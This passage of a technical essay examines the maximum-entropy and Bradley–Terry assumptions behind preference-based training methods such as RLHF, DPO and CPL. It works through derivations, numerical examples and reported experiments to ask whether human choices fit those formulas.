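# Maximum-entropy assumptions in preference-based training, and whether human choices fit them

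## What does it mean to model a choice as reward plus noise?

In preference-based training, people compare two samples of an AI system's behaviour and mark the one they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what they marked. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) groups it with imitation of good answers and practice on problems with checkable solutions, as training that follows a model's first pass over web text. Lambert associates preference-based training mainly with the style of a model's answers.

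Preference-based training methods differ in their details, but most use two exponential formulas. One gives the probability that a person will pick a given option, and the other gives the probability with which the trained system should produce a given output. Both are called "maximum entropy" because each describes the most random behaviour that still earns a certain average reward. Whether people choose this way is a separate question from whether a machine should act this way, but it is easy to confuse the two.

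Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. An annotator, a person paid to compare answers, sees two replies. Reply A gives the advice in three sentences, and reply B gives the same advice in six bullet points. The annotator clicks A. On its face, that click gives a training algorithm one bit of information, that the annotator chose A over B on this prompt, this time. It doesn't show whether A was far better or only slightly better, or whether another annotator would have clicked B.

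*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts with a dataset of triples, each containing a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Without a model, even a large dataset of this kind gives only a win rate for each pair of responses that annotators compared. But a language model can produce far more responses than people could compare, so developers need a rule for generalizing to the other pairs. The usual rule assigns a number to every response.

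That number is the reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The system's policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. Traditionally an engineer writes the reward by hand, which can easily go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten reward with a learned one. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language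 model towards responses that score well. The reference model is the language model before that last step.

### From a reward to a click

If people always picked the option with the higher reward, a single pair of contradictory clicks would be impossible to explain. So the standard model lets them miss. In Boltzmann-rational choice, the probability of picking option i grows exponentially with its reward:

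$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(b\, r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(b\, r_j)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of option i, the sum runs over everything on offer, and b, which is zero or more, is the choice precision: how reliably the person picks the better option. With only two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b\,(r_A - r_B)\right)}$$

which is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the reward gap. Take a gap of 1 in favour of A. With b = 0 the annotator clicks A 50% of the time, which is to say at random. With b = 1 the figure is about 73%, and with b = 3 about 95%. Many papers write the formula without any b. That amounts to fixing b at 1 and letting the size of the rewards do its work.

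The model is easier to handle in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, because the log-odds of A over B equal b times the reward gap. This implies that close calls produce more apparent mistakes than easy ones, which seems right. It also implies that the gaps add up, which is a much stronger requirement. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then with b = 1 each gap is 1, the gap between A and C is 2, and A must beat C about 88% of the time. If annotators preferred A to C only 60% of the time, no set of rewards would fit all three rates. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds exactly when each response to a prompt can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of the two responses' numbers.

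If the reward model scores A one point above B, then (with b = 1) it gives a 73% chance that the annotator clicks A. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the click that occurred, which is 0.31 for a click on A and 1.31 for a click on B. The push on the gap between the scores is proportional to the probability of the option that was not clicked, so a click on A pushes the gap by 0.27 towards A, while the less expected click on B pushes it by 0.73 towards B. Adding ten points to both scores changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on the gap. A reward of this kind therefore has no natural zero, and a single score has no meaning without another to compare it with.

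The formula doesn't specify where the noise comes from. Economists call the two-option version the binary logit (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). In that model, a person acts on a hidden utility plus a random disturbance, which can stand for almost anything. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats it as error, with annotators making more mistakes when two options are close together. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise presents Boltzmann choice as a model of someone unable to optimise their true reward, and separates it from learning and exploration, which need further assumptions. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), the probability instead comes from the choice of which human to ask. On that reading, a 73% win rate for the short carpet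 answer may mean that 73 annotators in 100 firmly like short answers, 27 firmly dislike them, and nobody has made a mistake. With one click per annotator, this disagreement yields the same data and fitted reward as a shared preference with random errors, though the two situations probably call for different chatbots.

Few people who use the Bradley–Terry model seem to believe it literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process and does not claim that human values are "literally scalar or logistic". Lambert calls the formulas a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF. An approximation can be good enough for ranking two chatbot answers and still give inaccurate probabilities that people will prefer one to the other.

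### From a reward to a policy

Designers mostly avoid training a language model to give the highest-scoring response every time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and that a policy trained only to maximize the score can collapse onto single high-reward answers. Designers therefore add a term to the objective that favors randomness or staying close to the starting model.

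Entropy measures how random a policy's responses are. It is minus the average logarithm of the probability the policy gives to each response it produces. A policy that always gives the same response has entropy 0, one that splits evenly between two responses has entropy 0.69, and one that splits 95 to 5 has about 0.20. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is 0 when the two models agree, and 0.11 when the reference model splits evenly between two responses and the policy splits 73 to 27. If the reference model gives every response the same probability, a KL penalty is the same as an entropy bonus apart from a constant.

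RLHF in its usual form looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

for each prompt x, where y is a response and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of drifting. The best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

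At the optimum, moving a small amount of probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. This holds only if the reward minus β times the log-ratio to the reference model is the same for every response. Solving this condition for a response's probability turns the logarithm into the exponential.

Suppose again that two responses differ in reward by 1. If the reference model splits evenly between them and β = 1, the trained policy gives the better response 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. If β is 1 but the reference model gives the worse response nine times out of ten, the trained policy gives the better one only 23% of the time, because a reward gap of 1 is then too small to outweigh the reference model's 9-to-1 odds. The 73% matches the annotator's rate only because β and b were both 1 and the reference model split evenly. An engineer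 picks β, whereas b is estimated from what people do.

### Two claims that come apart

The claim that people's choices follow the Boltzmann formula is descriptive, and data can refute it. Choosing to train a policy that maximises reward plus an entropy or KL term is a design decision, and the policy's exponential form follows from it as a theorem. That decision may be unwise, but data on human choices can't show it to be false.

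Rafailov and colleagues argue against plain imitation with the example of a misconception that half of all people might believe. A language model should know that the misconception is common, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. The example also shows that a designer can treat how often people make a choice as evidence about them without having the model make that choice equally often.

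The two claims also have different origins. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo documented the two-option model in 1928, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) recounts, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sports competitions as its most notable areas of application. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce took a similar approach to choice among any number of options. Separately, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) sought to infer what drivers value from noisy, imperfect records of their routes, and used the principle of maximum entropy to define a probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions. In that work, the formula for a near-optimal policy also serves as a description of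 people, which may be one source of the later confusion. In 2011, two groups independently introduced learning from pairwise preferences to reinforcement learning.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) then scaled that idea up to Atari games and simulated robots. It makes the claim about people without the claim about the policy. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model by assuming that the probability of picking a clip depends exponentially on its summed reward. Since human raters slip at some constant rate even on easy pairs, the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, however large the difference in reward. They trained the policy to maximize total reward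 using standard reinforcement learning algorithms, with no reference model and no KL penalty for leaving one. They did adjust an entropy bonus in the robot tasks, but to keep the agent exploring while the reward estimate was still changing.

Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, is the reverse case. It keeps the KL penalty, and with it the exponential policy, but drops Bradley–Terry. It replaces the hidden reward with the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn rival, which is defined whatever people's choices look like. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 to 30. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce this, because the reward gaps A−B, B−C and C−A must add up to zero, and these preferences require all three to be positive. Yet each response still has an average win rate. If the three come up equally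 often as rivals, their win rates are equal, and the policy formula gives the unchanged reference model as the optimal policy, whether or not one likes that outcome.

Much current practice uses the two claims together. Ziegler and colleagues brought reward models and KL distances to language models in 2019, in a paper that Lambert describes as strikingly similar to modern RLHF. Their pipeline applies the claims in separate stages, so an engineer can change the reward model without changing the policy objective, or vice versa. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and the related Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) each combine the claims in a single loss, which trains the policy directly on people's recorded choices.

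## How do DPO and CPL turn comparisons into a policy?

Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model to people's comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It inverts the formula that gives the best policy for a reward, so that any policy implies a reward, and then trains the policy until the implied rewards fit the comparisons. CPL does the same for behaviour made of many steps, such as a robot opening a drawer, but it needs a different assumption about what people are comparing.

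### DPO, step by step

The derivation begins with a design choice, the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. With the constant of proportionality written out, its solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that no other policy does better, solve the formula for r and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

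$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique best policy.

That argument relies on two assumptions about the models and none about people. Rafailov and colleagues make it for a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning the model can set the probability of each response separately. The reference model must also give every response a nonzero probability, because a response that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

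In the forward direction the formula is nearly useless for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. For replies of 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10^470 texts. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This step is only algebra. The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute. The second is still intractable, but it depends only on the prompt.

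Suppose the model has only three possible replies to the question about wine on a wool carpet: the short answer A, the bulleted answer B, and C, which recommends bleach. Their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, the reference model gives them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and β is 1. The best policy then gives them probabilities of 47%, 43% and 10%. Their implicit rewards are 0.86, −0.14 and −1.14. Each is lower than the true reward by 0.14, which is β log Z for this prompt, so the differences between the implicit rewards are the same as those between the true rewards.

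Gaps are all that the Bradley–Terry model uses, and here the claim about people comes in. Assume that annotators choose by Bradley–Terry, with the precision b fixed at 1. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β log Z drops out of the difference, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

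where σ is the logistic function. The reward has disappeared from the formula. The cancellation would survive a change of curve, as long as the probability depended only on the reward gap. Christiano and colleagues' version, in which raters answer at random 10% of the time, would do. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for people who rank several replies at once.

What remains is ordinary statistical fitting. Replace π* with the network in training, π_θ, and choose its weights to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. For a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l the loss is

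$$-\log \sigma\left(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\right), \qquad \text{where} \qquad u(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here u(y) is the network's current implicit reward for reply y. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset. It normally starts from the reference model, where every implicit reward is 0 and every predicted preference is 50%. Each comparison pushes up the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that both can still lose probability to other replies. As when fitting a reward model, the push is proportional to the predicted probability of the opposite choice, here multiplied by β. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

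A mild preference among annotators can require a very large change in the model. If they pick A over B 73% of the time and β is 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10, which makes the trained policy's odds of A over B about 22,000 times the reference model's.

The minimum of this loss is the policy that RLHF targets only if three more conditions hold: the clicks follow Bradley–Terry, there are enough of them on enough different pairs, and the network can represent π*. On the last point, Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as log-ratios loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same clicks and have the same best policy, and among all such equivalent rewards exactly one is β times a log-ratio. But this proof also assumes that the policy can be any distribution.

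Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in a setting where they knew the reward. A language model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier both supplied the comparisons and scored the results. At every distance from the reference model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's scores. The two methods share an objective, so the difference must lie in how well each one optimises it. The text that the classifier scored as more positive always won the comparison, so the Bradley–Terry claim was false in this experiment, but DPO still worked. On human comparisons of Reddit summaries, DPO did about as well as PPO or somewhat better. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

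### From one reply to many steps

In DPO's setting, each episode is a single response to a prompt. A robot arm makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the state in which it makes the next. To train such a robot, people compare segments, which are short sequences of states and actions. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the rewards within each segment. This sum is called the partial return.

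*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a problem with partial return using a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Suppose one clip shows a robot moving towards the goal and another shows it moving away, and the robot doesn't reach the goal in either. Both clips have a partial return of 0, so a model based on partial return predicts that people will split evenly between them.

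CPL instead assumes that people compare segments by their regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) defines regret using three quantities. The value V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent can expect from state s onwards. Q*(s,a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and then acts optimally. The advantage A*(s,a) is Q*(s,a) minus V*(s), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages, so it is zero when every action in the segment is optimal.

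Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, but the first has no regret and the second has a regret of 4, because the agent has spent two steps and now needs two more to get back to where it was. Under the regret model, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is σ(4), or 98%. The definition also counts a good decision as good when its outcome is unlucky, because Q* averages over everything that might follow an action.

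With the two segments marked + for preferred and − for rejected, and with a discount factor γ that shrinks the weight of later steps, the regret model is

$$P(\sigma^+ \text{ over } \sigma^-) = \sigma\left(\sum_{+} \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{-} \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

Knox and colleagues regard this as a better description of human comparisons than partial return. It also suits CPL's algebra. Hejna and colleagues now add the design choice, an entropy bonus with weight α at every step. Within a single state this is the same problem as DPO's, with Q* in place of the reward and no reference model, so the best policy is proportional to exp(Q*/α). The value of the state, which now includes the bonus, turns out to be α times the logarithm of the normaliser. Dividing by the normaliser is therefore the same as subtracting V* in the exponent:

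$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

In DPO the normaliser cancels because both replies share a prompt. Two robot clips usually pass through different states, so their normalisers might not cancel. The regret model avoids this problem because an advantage already subtracts the value of the state. With partial return, the values of the first and last states would remain and would have to be learned separately.

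Substituting α log π for the advantage gives CPL's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \sum_{+} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{-} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

CPL training makes the actions in preferred segments more probable relative to those in rejected segments. Like SimPO, a later method for language models, CPL has no reference model in its loss.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model and a network that can represent that policy. They also prove that, with any amount of data, CPL learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function. This second guarantee holds even for a badly trained policy, because any policy π that gives every action some probability is optimal, in the entropy-adjusted sense, for the reward α log π.

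With limited data, very different policies can minimize the loss. Hejna and colleagues describe a single state with three actions, where people have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy that gives those two actions 50% each attains the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives them 10% each and the third action 80%. To discourage policies like the second, they multiply the log-probabilities of the rejected segment by a factor λ below 1, usually 0.5, which favours policies that stay close to the actions in the data. This change is sensible, but the modified loss is no longer the likelihood of the regret model, and the convergence proof covers only the unmodified loss.

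DPO is the one-step case of a close relative of CPL. If the episode ends after a single action, the advantage is the reward minus the value of the state. Two responses to the same prompt share that value, so it cancels, and the regret model becomes Bradley–Terry on rewards. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for leaving the reference model changes the identity to

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

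and substituting this into the one-step model gives the DPO loss, with α in the role of β. Over longer segments it gives a many-step version of DPO. Researchers still build on that version for control problems: Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, combine it with labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe.

Generalising DPO to CPL changes what the method assumes about people. In DPO, the designer chooses β and the reference model, and the annotator's choice is assumed to depend only on the reward. CPL's preference model uses the entropy-adjusted advantage, so changing α also changes the prediction about how people choose.

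### What the CPL experiments tested

The main experiments used six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and picking objects out of a bin. Hejna and colleagues trained policies to a target success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 episodes from each and took 64-step segments from them. They then trained CPL on comparisons of these segments, without further practice in the simulator. They mainly compared CPL with P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, one that learns only from recorded data.

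When the policy received numerical readings of the scene and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. It did better still when every pair of segments was labelled. When the policy worked from camera images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth with every pair labelled, but the two were about level on most tasks with one comparison per segment. CPL was also smaller and faster to train than P-IQL, with 2.1 million parameters against 9.6 million and a training time of 10.2 hours against 16.5. The reported success rate for each method is the peak of its averaged learning curve, which somewhat overstates the performance of all of them.

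The labels for these segments came from an oracle rather than from people. Hejna and colleagues had trained this oracle to a 100% success rate with soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. In each comparison, the segment with the lower regret by the oracle's estimates counted as preferred. The labels were thus based on a maximum-entropy agent's estimates of regret, which is very nearly what CPL assumes. The experiments show that CPL can recover a good policy when its assumption about the labeller is roughly true, but they do not test whether the assumption is true of people.

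CPL's wins over P-IQL are weak evidence about people for another reason. P-IQL assumes that labels reflect partial return, but when they reflect regret, the reward it learns is an estimate of the advantage. Knox and colleagues show that an exact advantage function, used as a reward, has the same optimal policies as the original reward. Hejna and colleagues extend this to the maximum-entropy setting and expect regret-based labels to help P-IQL, if anything. The wrong assumption therefore did P-IQL little harm, and CPL's lead more likely comes from training fewer networks and passing fewer errors between them.

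To label comparisons, Hejna and colleagues tried several ways of computing the oracle's advantages, including α log π, the identity on which CPL rests. The methods disagreed in practice, although in theory they all give the same number, and the team chose the one that usually agreed best with the others. If the identity holds only loosely for a fully trained maximum-entropy agent in a simulator, it is hard to see why it should hold closely for a human rater.

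A smaller set of experiments used real human comparisons on D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour that includes data from two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker. Each "expert" dataset had 100 human preferences, and each "replay" dataset had 500. Preference Transformer, the third method in the table, learns a more elaborate reward model than P-IQL and then uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Higher scores are better.

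| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker-Medium-Expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker-Medium-Replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

CPL did much better than P-IQL on Hopper-Medium-Expert and much worse on Walker-Medium-Replay. It had one clear win, one clear loss and two fairly close results against Preference Transformer. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker preferences may not follow the regret model, because a single user gave them using a rule planned in advance. That is plausible, but if the same user labelled the other datasets in the same way, CPL's good results there are not evidence for the regret model either.

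A hundred comparisons are too few for CPL, so Hejna and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict the user's choice between two whole segments, then used it to label the rest of the data. CPL learned mostly from these predictions. Because the pipelines differ in so many parts, we can't tell from the scores which account of human choice is right.

### Perfect behaviour with regret

Ordinary regret and CPL's entropy-adjusted version can differ even for clips in which every action is optimal. Suppose one clip shows a robot taking five screws from a tray. At each step it has ten possible actions, all equally good because any screw will do. Another clip shows a robot turning a key through five positions. It also has ten possible actions at each step, but one is clearly best and the others jam the lock. Both robots act perfectly, so both clips have an ordinary regret of zero, and the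 ordinary regret model predicts that people will split 50–50 between them.

CPL instead predicts that about three people in four will prefer the key clip, purely because the robot had fewer good alternatives. The maximum-entropy policy spreads its probability evenly over the ten screws, so each choice of screw has a log-probability of ln(1/10), or −2.30. With α = 0.1, that is an advantage of −0.23 per step, and with no discounting the five steps add up to −1.15. At the lock, the policy gives the right movement a probability close to 1, so its log-probability and the clip's total are both close to 0. The gap is 1.15, and σ(1.15) is 76%. The odds grow with clip length, from about 3 to 1 at five steps to 100 to 1 at twenty.

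The disagreement comes from the value of the state. For a maximum-entropy agent, a state with ten equally good actions is worth α ln 10 more than any one of those actions, because the agent receives a bonus for choosing among them at random. An optimal agent's behaviour therefore has positive regret, on average α times the entropy of its policy at each step.

If people are indifferent between the two clips, CPL should predict 50% for every choice of screws. It can do so only if the policy makes the right movement of the key no more probable than each individual screw, which means at most 10%. Comparisons in which the robot jams the lock would push that probability back up. The trained policy would be a compromise, and the size of its error would depend on how many comparisons of each kind the dataset contained.

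A reference policy lets CPL score each action relative to how common it was to begin with, but this solves only part of the problem. When all actions are equally good, as with the screws, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy itself, so every log-ratio is zero and the tray clip has no regret. But the key clip now scores higher for departing from the reference. If the reference policy chooses evenly among the ten movements, the right one has a log-ratio of ln 10, the five steps add up to +1.15, and the predicted preference is 76% again.

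The prediction then depends on the probability that the reference policy gave to the right movement. If that was 50%, CPL would predict a 59% preference for the key clip. At 90% the prediction would fall to 51%, and at 1% it would rise to 91%. So the reference policy removes the effect only where it is already almost optimal, and there is little left to learn there. Elsewhere, instead of implying that people prefer situations with few good options, the model implies that they prefer good moves the reference policy would not have made. I know of no reason to attribute either preference to people.

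DPO does not have this problem, because two replies to one prompt start from the same state. If they are equally good, each always gets a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The same is true of longer segments if they start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness or discounting, because the values of the states in between then cancel. Hejna and colleagues suggest applying CPL to conversations of several turns, but the user's replies there are unpredictable, so the condition of no randomness is not met.

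### When the network cannot represent the best policy

Both derivations assume that the network can represent the best policy, but the network in CPL's MetaWorld experiments could not. Its policy picked a target action in each state and added random noise of a fixed size. Such a policy is equally random in every state, so it cannot be more random with the tray of screws than with the lock, or the reverse. It cannot favour passing an obstacle on the left and on the right without also favouring the middle. Its log π is the negative squared distance between the target action and the recorded one, up to constants, so the loss pulls the policy towards the actions in preferred segments and away from those in rejected ones. This is reasonable whether or not the maximum-entropy assumption holds, and it may explain much of CPL's success.

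Language models have a version of the same limitation. A network has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses, so changing its weights to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, among the implicit rewards the network can express, DPO selects the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If the network can express the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO finds the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the annotators saw.

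Their example has three replies, which can be called good, best and poor, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the three replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At the start, θ = 0, so each reply has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. This model can make the good reply more likely only by making the best reply less likely.

Suppose β = 1 and nearly all the comparisons are between the good reply and the poor one. Annotators prefer the good reply 73% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts, and DPO matches that figure by setting θ to 1. This lowers the probability of the best reply from 33% to 9% and the average reward to 0.85. If nearly all the comparisons had been between the good reply and the best one, DPO would have raised the probability of the best reply to 51% and the average reward to 1.20. With the same one-parameter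 policy, RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the probability of the best reply to about 66% and the average reward to 1.42. In all three cases, the annotators have the same preferences, which follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and there is unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation.

A model with one parameter is a great simplification. The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues also relies on a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference model, and RLHF's advantage depends on an accurate reward model. Experiments are needed to show how much this failure matters for a network with billions of parameters. Their best evidence comes from testing AuxDPO, a modified method that gives each response in the dataset its own adjustable number to absorb reward differences that the policy cannot express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference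 data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25% correctly, the DPO version 27% and the AuxDPO version 39%. The theory predicts a gain, and this one is large, but the extra adjustable numbers might also help for other reasons.

A larger network should reduce this problem, but it does not help with preferences that no reward can reproduce, which Wills and colleagues analyse. They add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, a sum that Bradley–Terry requires to be zero. They call the average of its square over random triples of responses the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero exactly when some set of rewards reproduces the preferences. When it is not zero and choice probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, DPO's error cannot fall below some positive minimum, however large the network, at least among networks whose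 scores stay within fixed bounds.

Preferences don't have to run in a circle for this to happen. In the earlier example, annotators preferred A to B and B to C 73% of the time, but A to C only 60%. The order is consistent, yet the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to about 1.6. If the three pairs come up equally often, DPO's best fit predicts 61%, 61% and 72%. It gets every majority preference right, but it predicts the strongest preference for the pair on which annotators are most divided. That may be good enough for ranking replies. But DPO also converts these log-odds into a policy, and with β = 0.1 a 61% preference multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 100, whereas a 73% preference would have multiplied them by 22,000.

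## Why use the maximum-entropy form, and where do its justifications stop?

The derivations of DPO and CPL assume the exponential formulas without justifying them. The arguments for these formulas come mainly from psychology, economics and information theory. Four of them concern people's choices and reach the same formula from quite different premises, some of which are much easier to believe about an annotator than others. A more recent argument concerns how a machine ought to choose.

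### Luce's axiom

Luce's 1959 argument starts from one condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), also known as Luce's choice axiom. It requires that the relative odds of choosing two options not depend on what else is available. If diners order soup twice as often as salad when those are the only options, they must still do so after the restaurant adds a curry. If some diners switch to the curry, orders for soup and salad must fall by the same percentage.

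Luce proved that choices obey this condition exactly when each option has a positive weight v, and the chance of picking an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. The result doesn't involve reward. Because the weights are positive, an analyst can always define an option's reward as the logarithm of its weight, and the exponential is then only notation. The exponential becomes a substantive claim when someone measures reward in another way, or when a method such as DPO relies on the size of the differences in reward between options.

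### Noise with a particular shape

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people judge each option by a hidden value plus random noise and pick whichever looks best at that moment. He assumed the noise followed a normal distribution. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random draws, the choice probabilities obey Luce's axiom exactly.

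Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof that can be described as a race between timers. Suppose each option i has a timer that rings after an independent, exponentially distributed wait with rate exp(r_i). The chance that option i's timer rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann formula with b = 1. The negative logarithm of each wait is r_i plus Gumbel noise, so the first timer to ring belongs to the option with the highest sum of r_i and noise.

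Yellott and the economist Daniel McFadden independently proved a converse. Under technical conditions, if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, choices satisfy Luce's axiom on menus of all sizes only when that distribution is Gumbel.

Yellott offers a reason why the noise in someone's head might be Gumbel. If someone takes one drink from a tray holding a coffee, a tea and a milk, their chance of taking coffee should presumably be the same as if the tray held five identical cups of each. Among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of cups. The best of five Gumbel draws has the same distribution as one draw, shifted up by ln 5, and every drink gets the same shift. With normal noise, the best of five draws varies less than a single draw, so the person would choose their favourite drink more often.

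The independence premise is weak because it gives each of five identical cups of coffee its own noise, although a person who wants coffee today presumably likes all five equally well. The problem doesn't show when every drink has the same number of cups. But if the tray held five coffees, one tea and one milk, and the person liked the three drinks equally, the model would raise the chance of coffee from 33% to 71%.

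### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They model this by assuming that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. They then choose the highest-entropy distribution that meets this constraint, on the principle that a modeller should build in no other information. This gives Boltzmann-rational choice, with a precision b that falls as ε rises.

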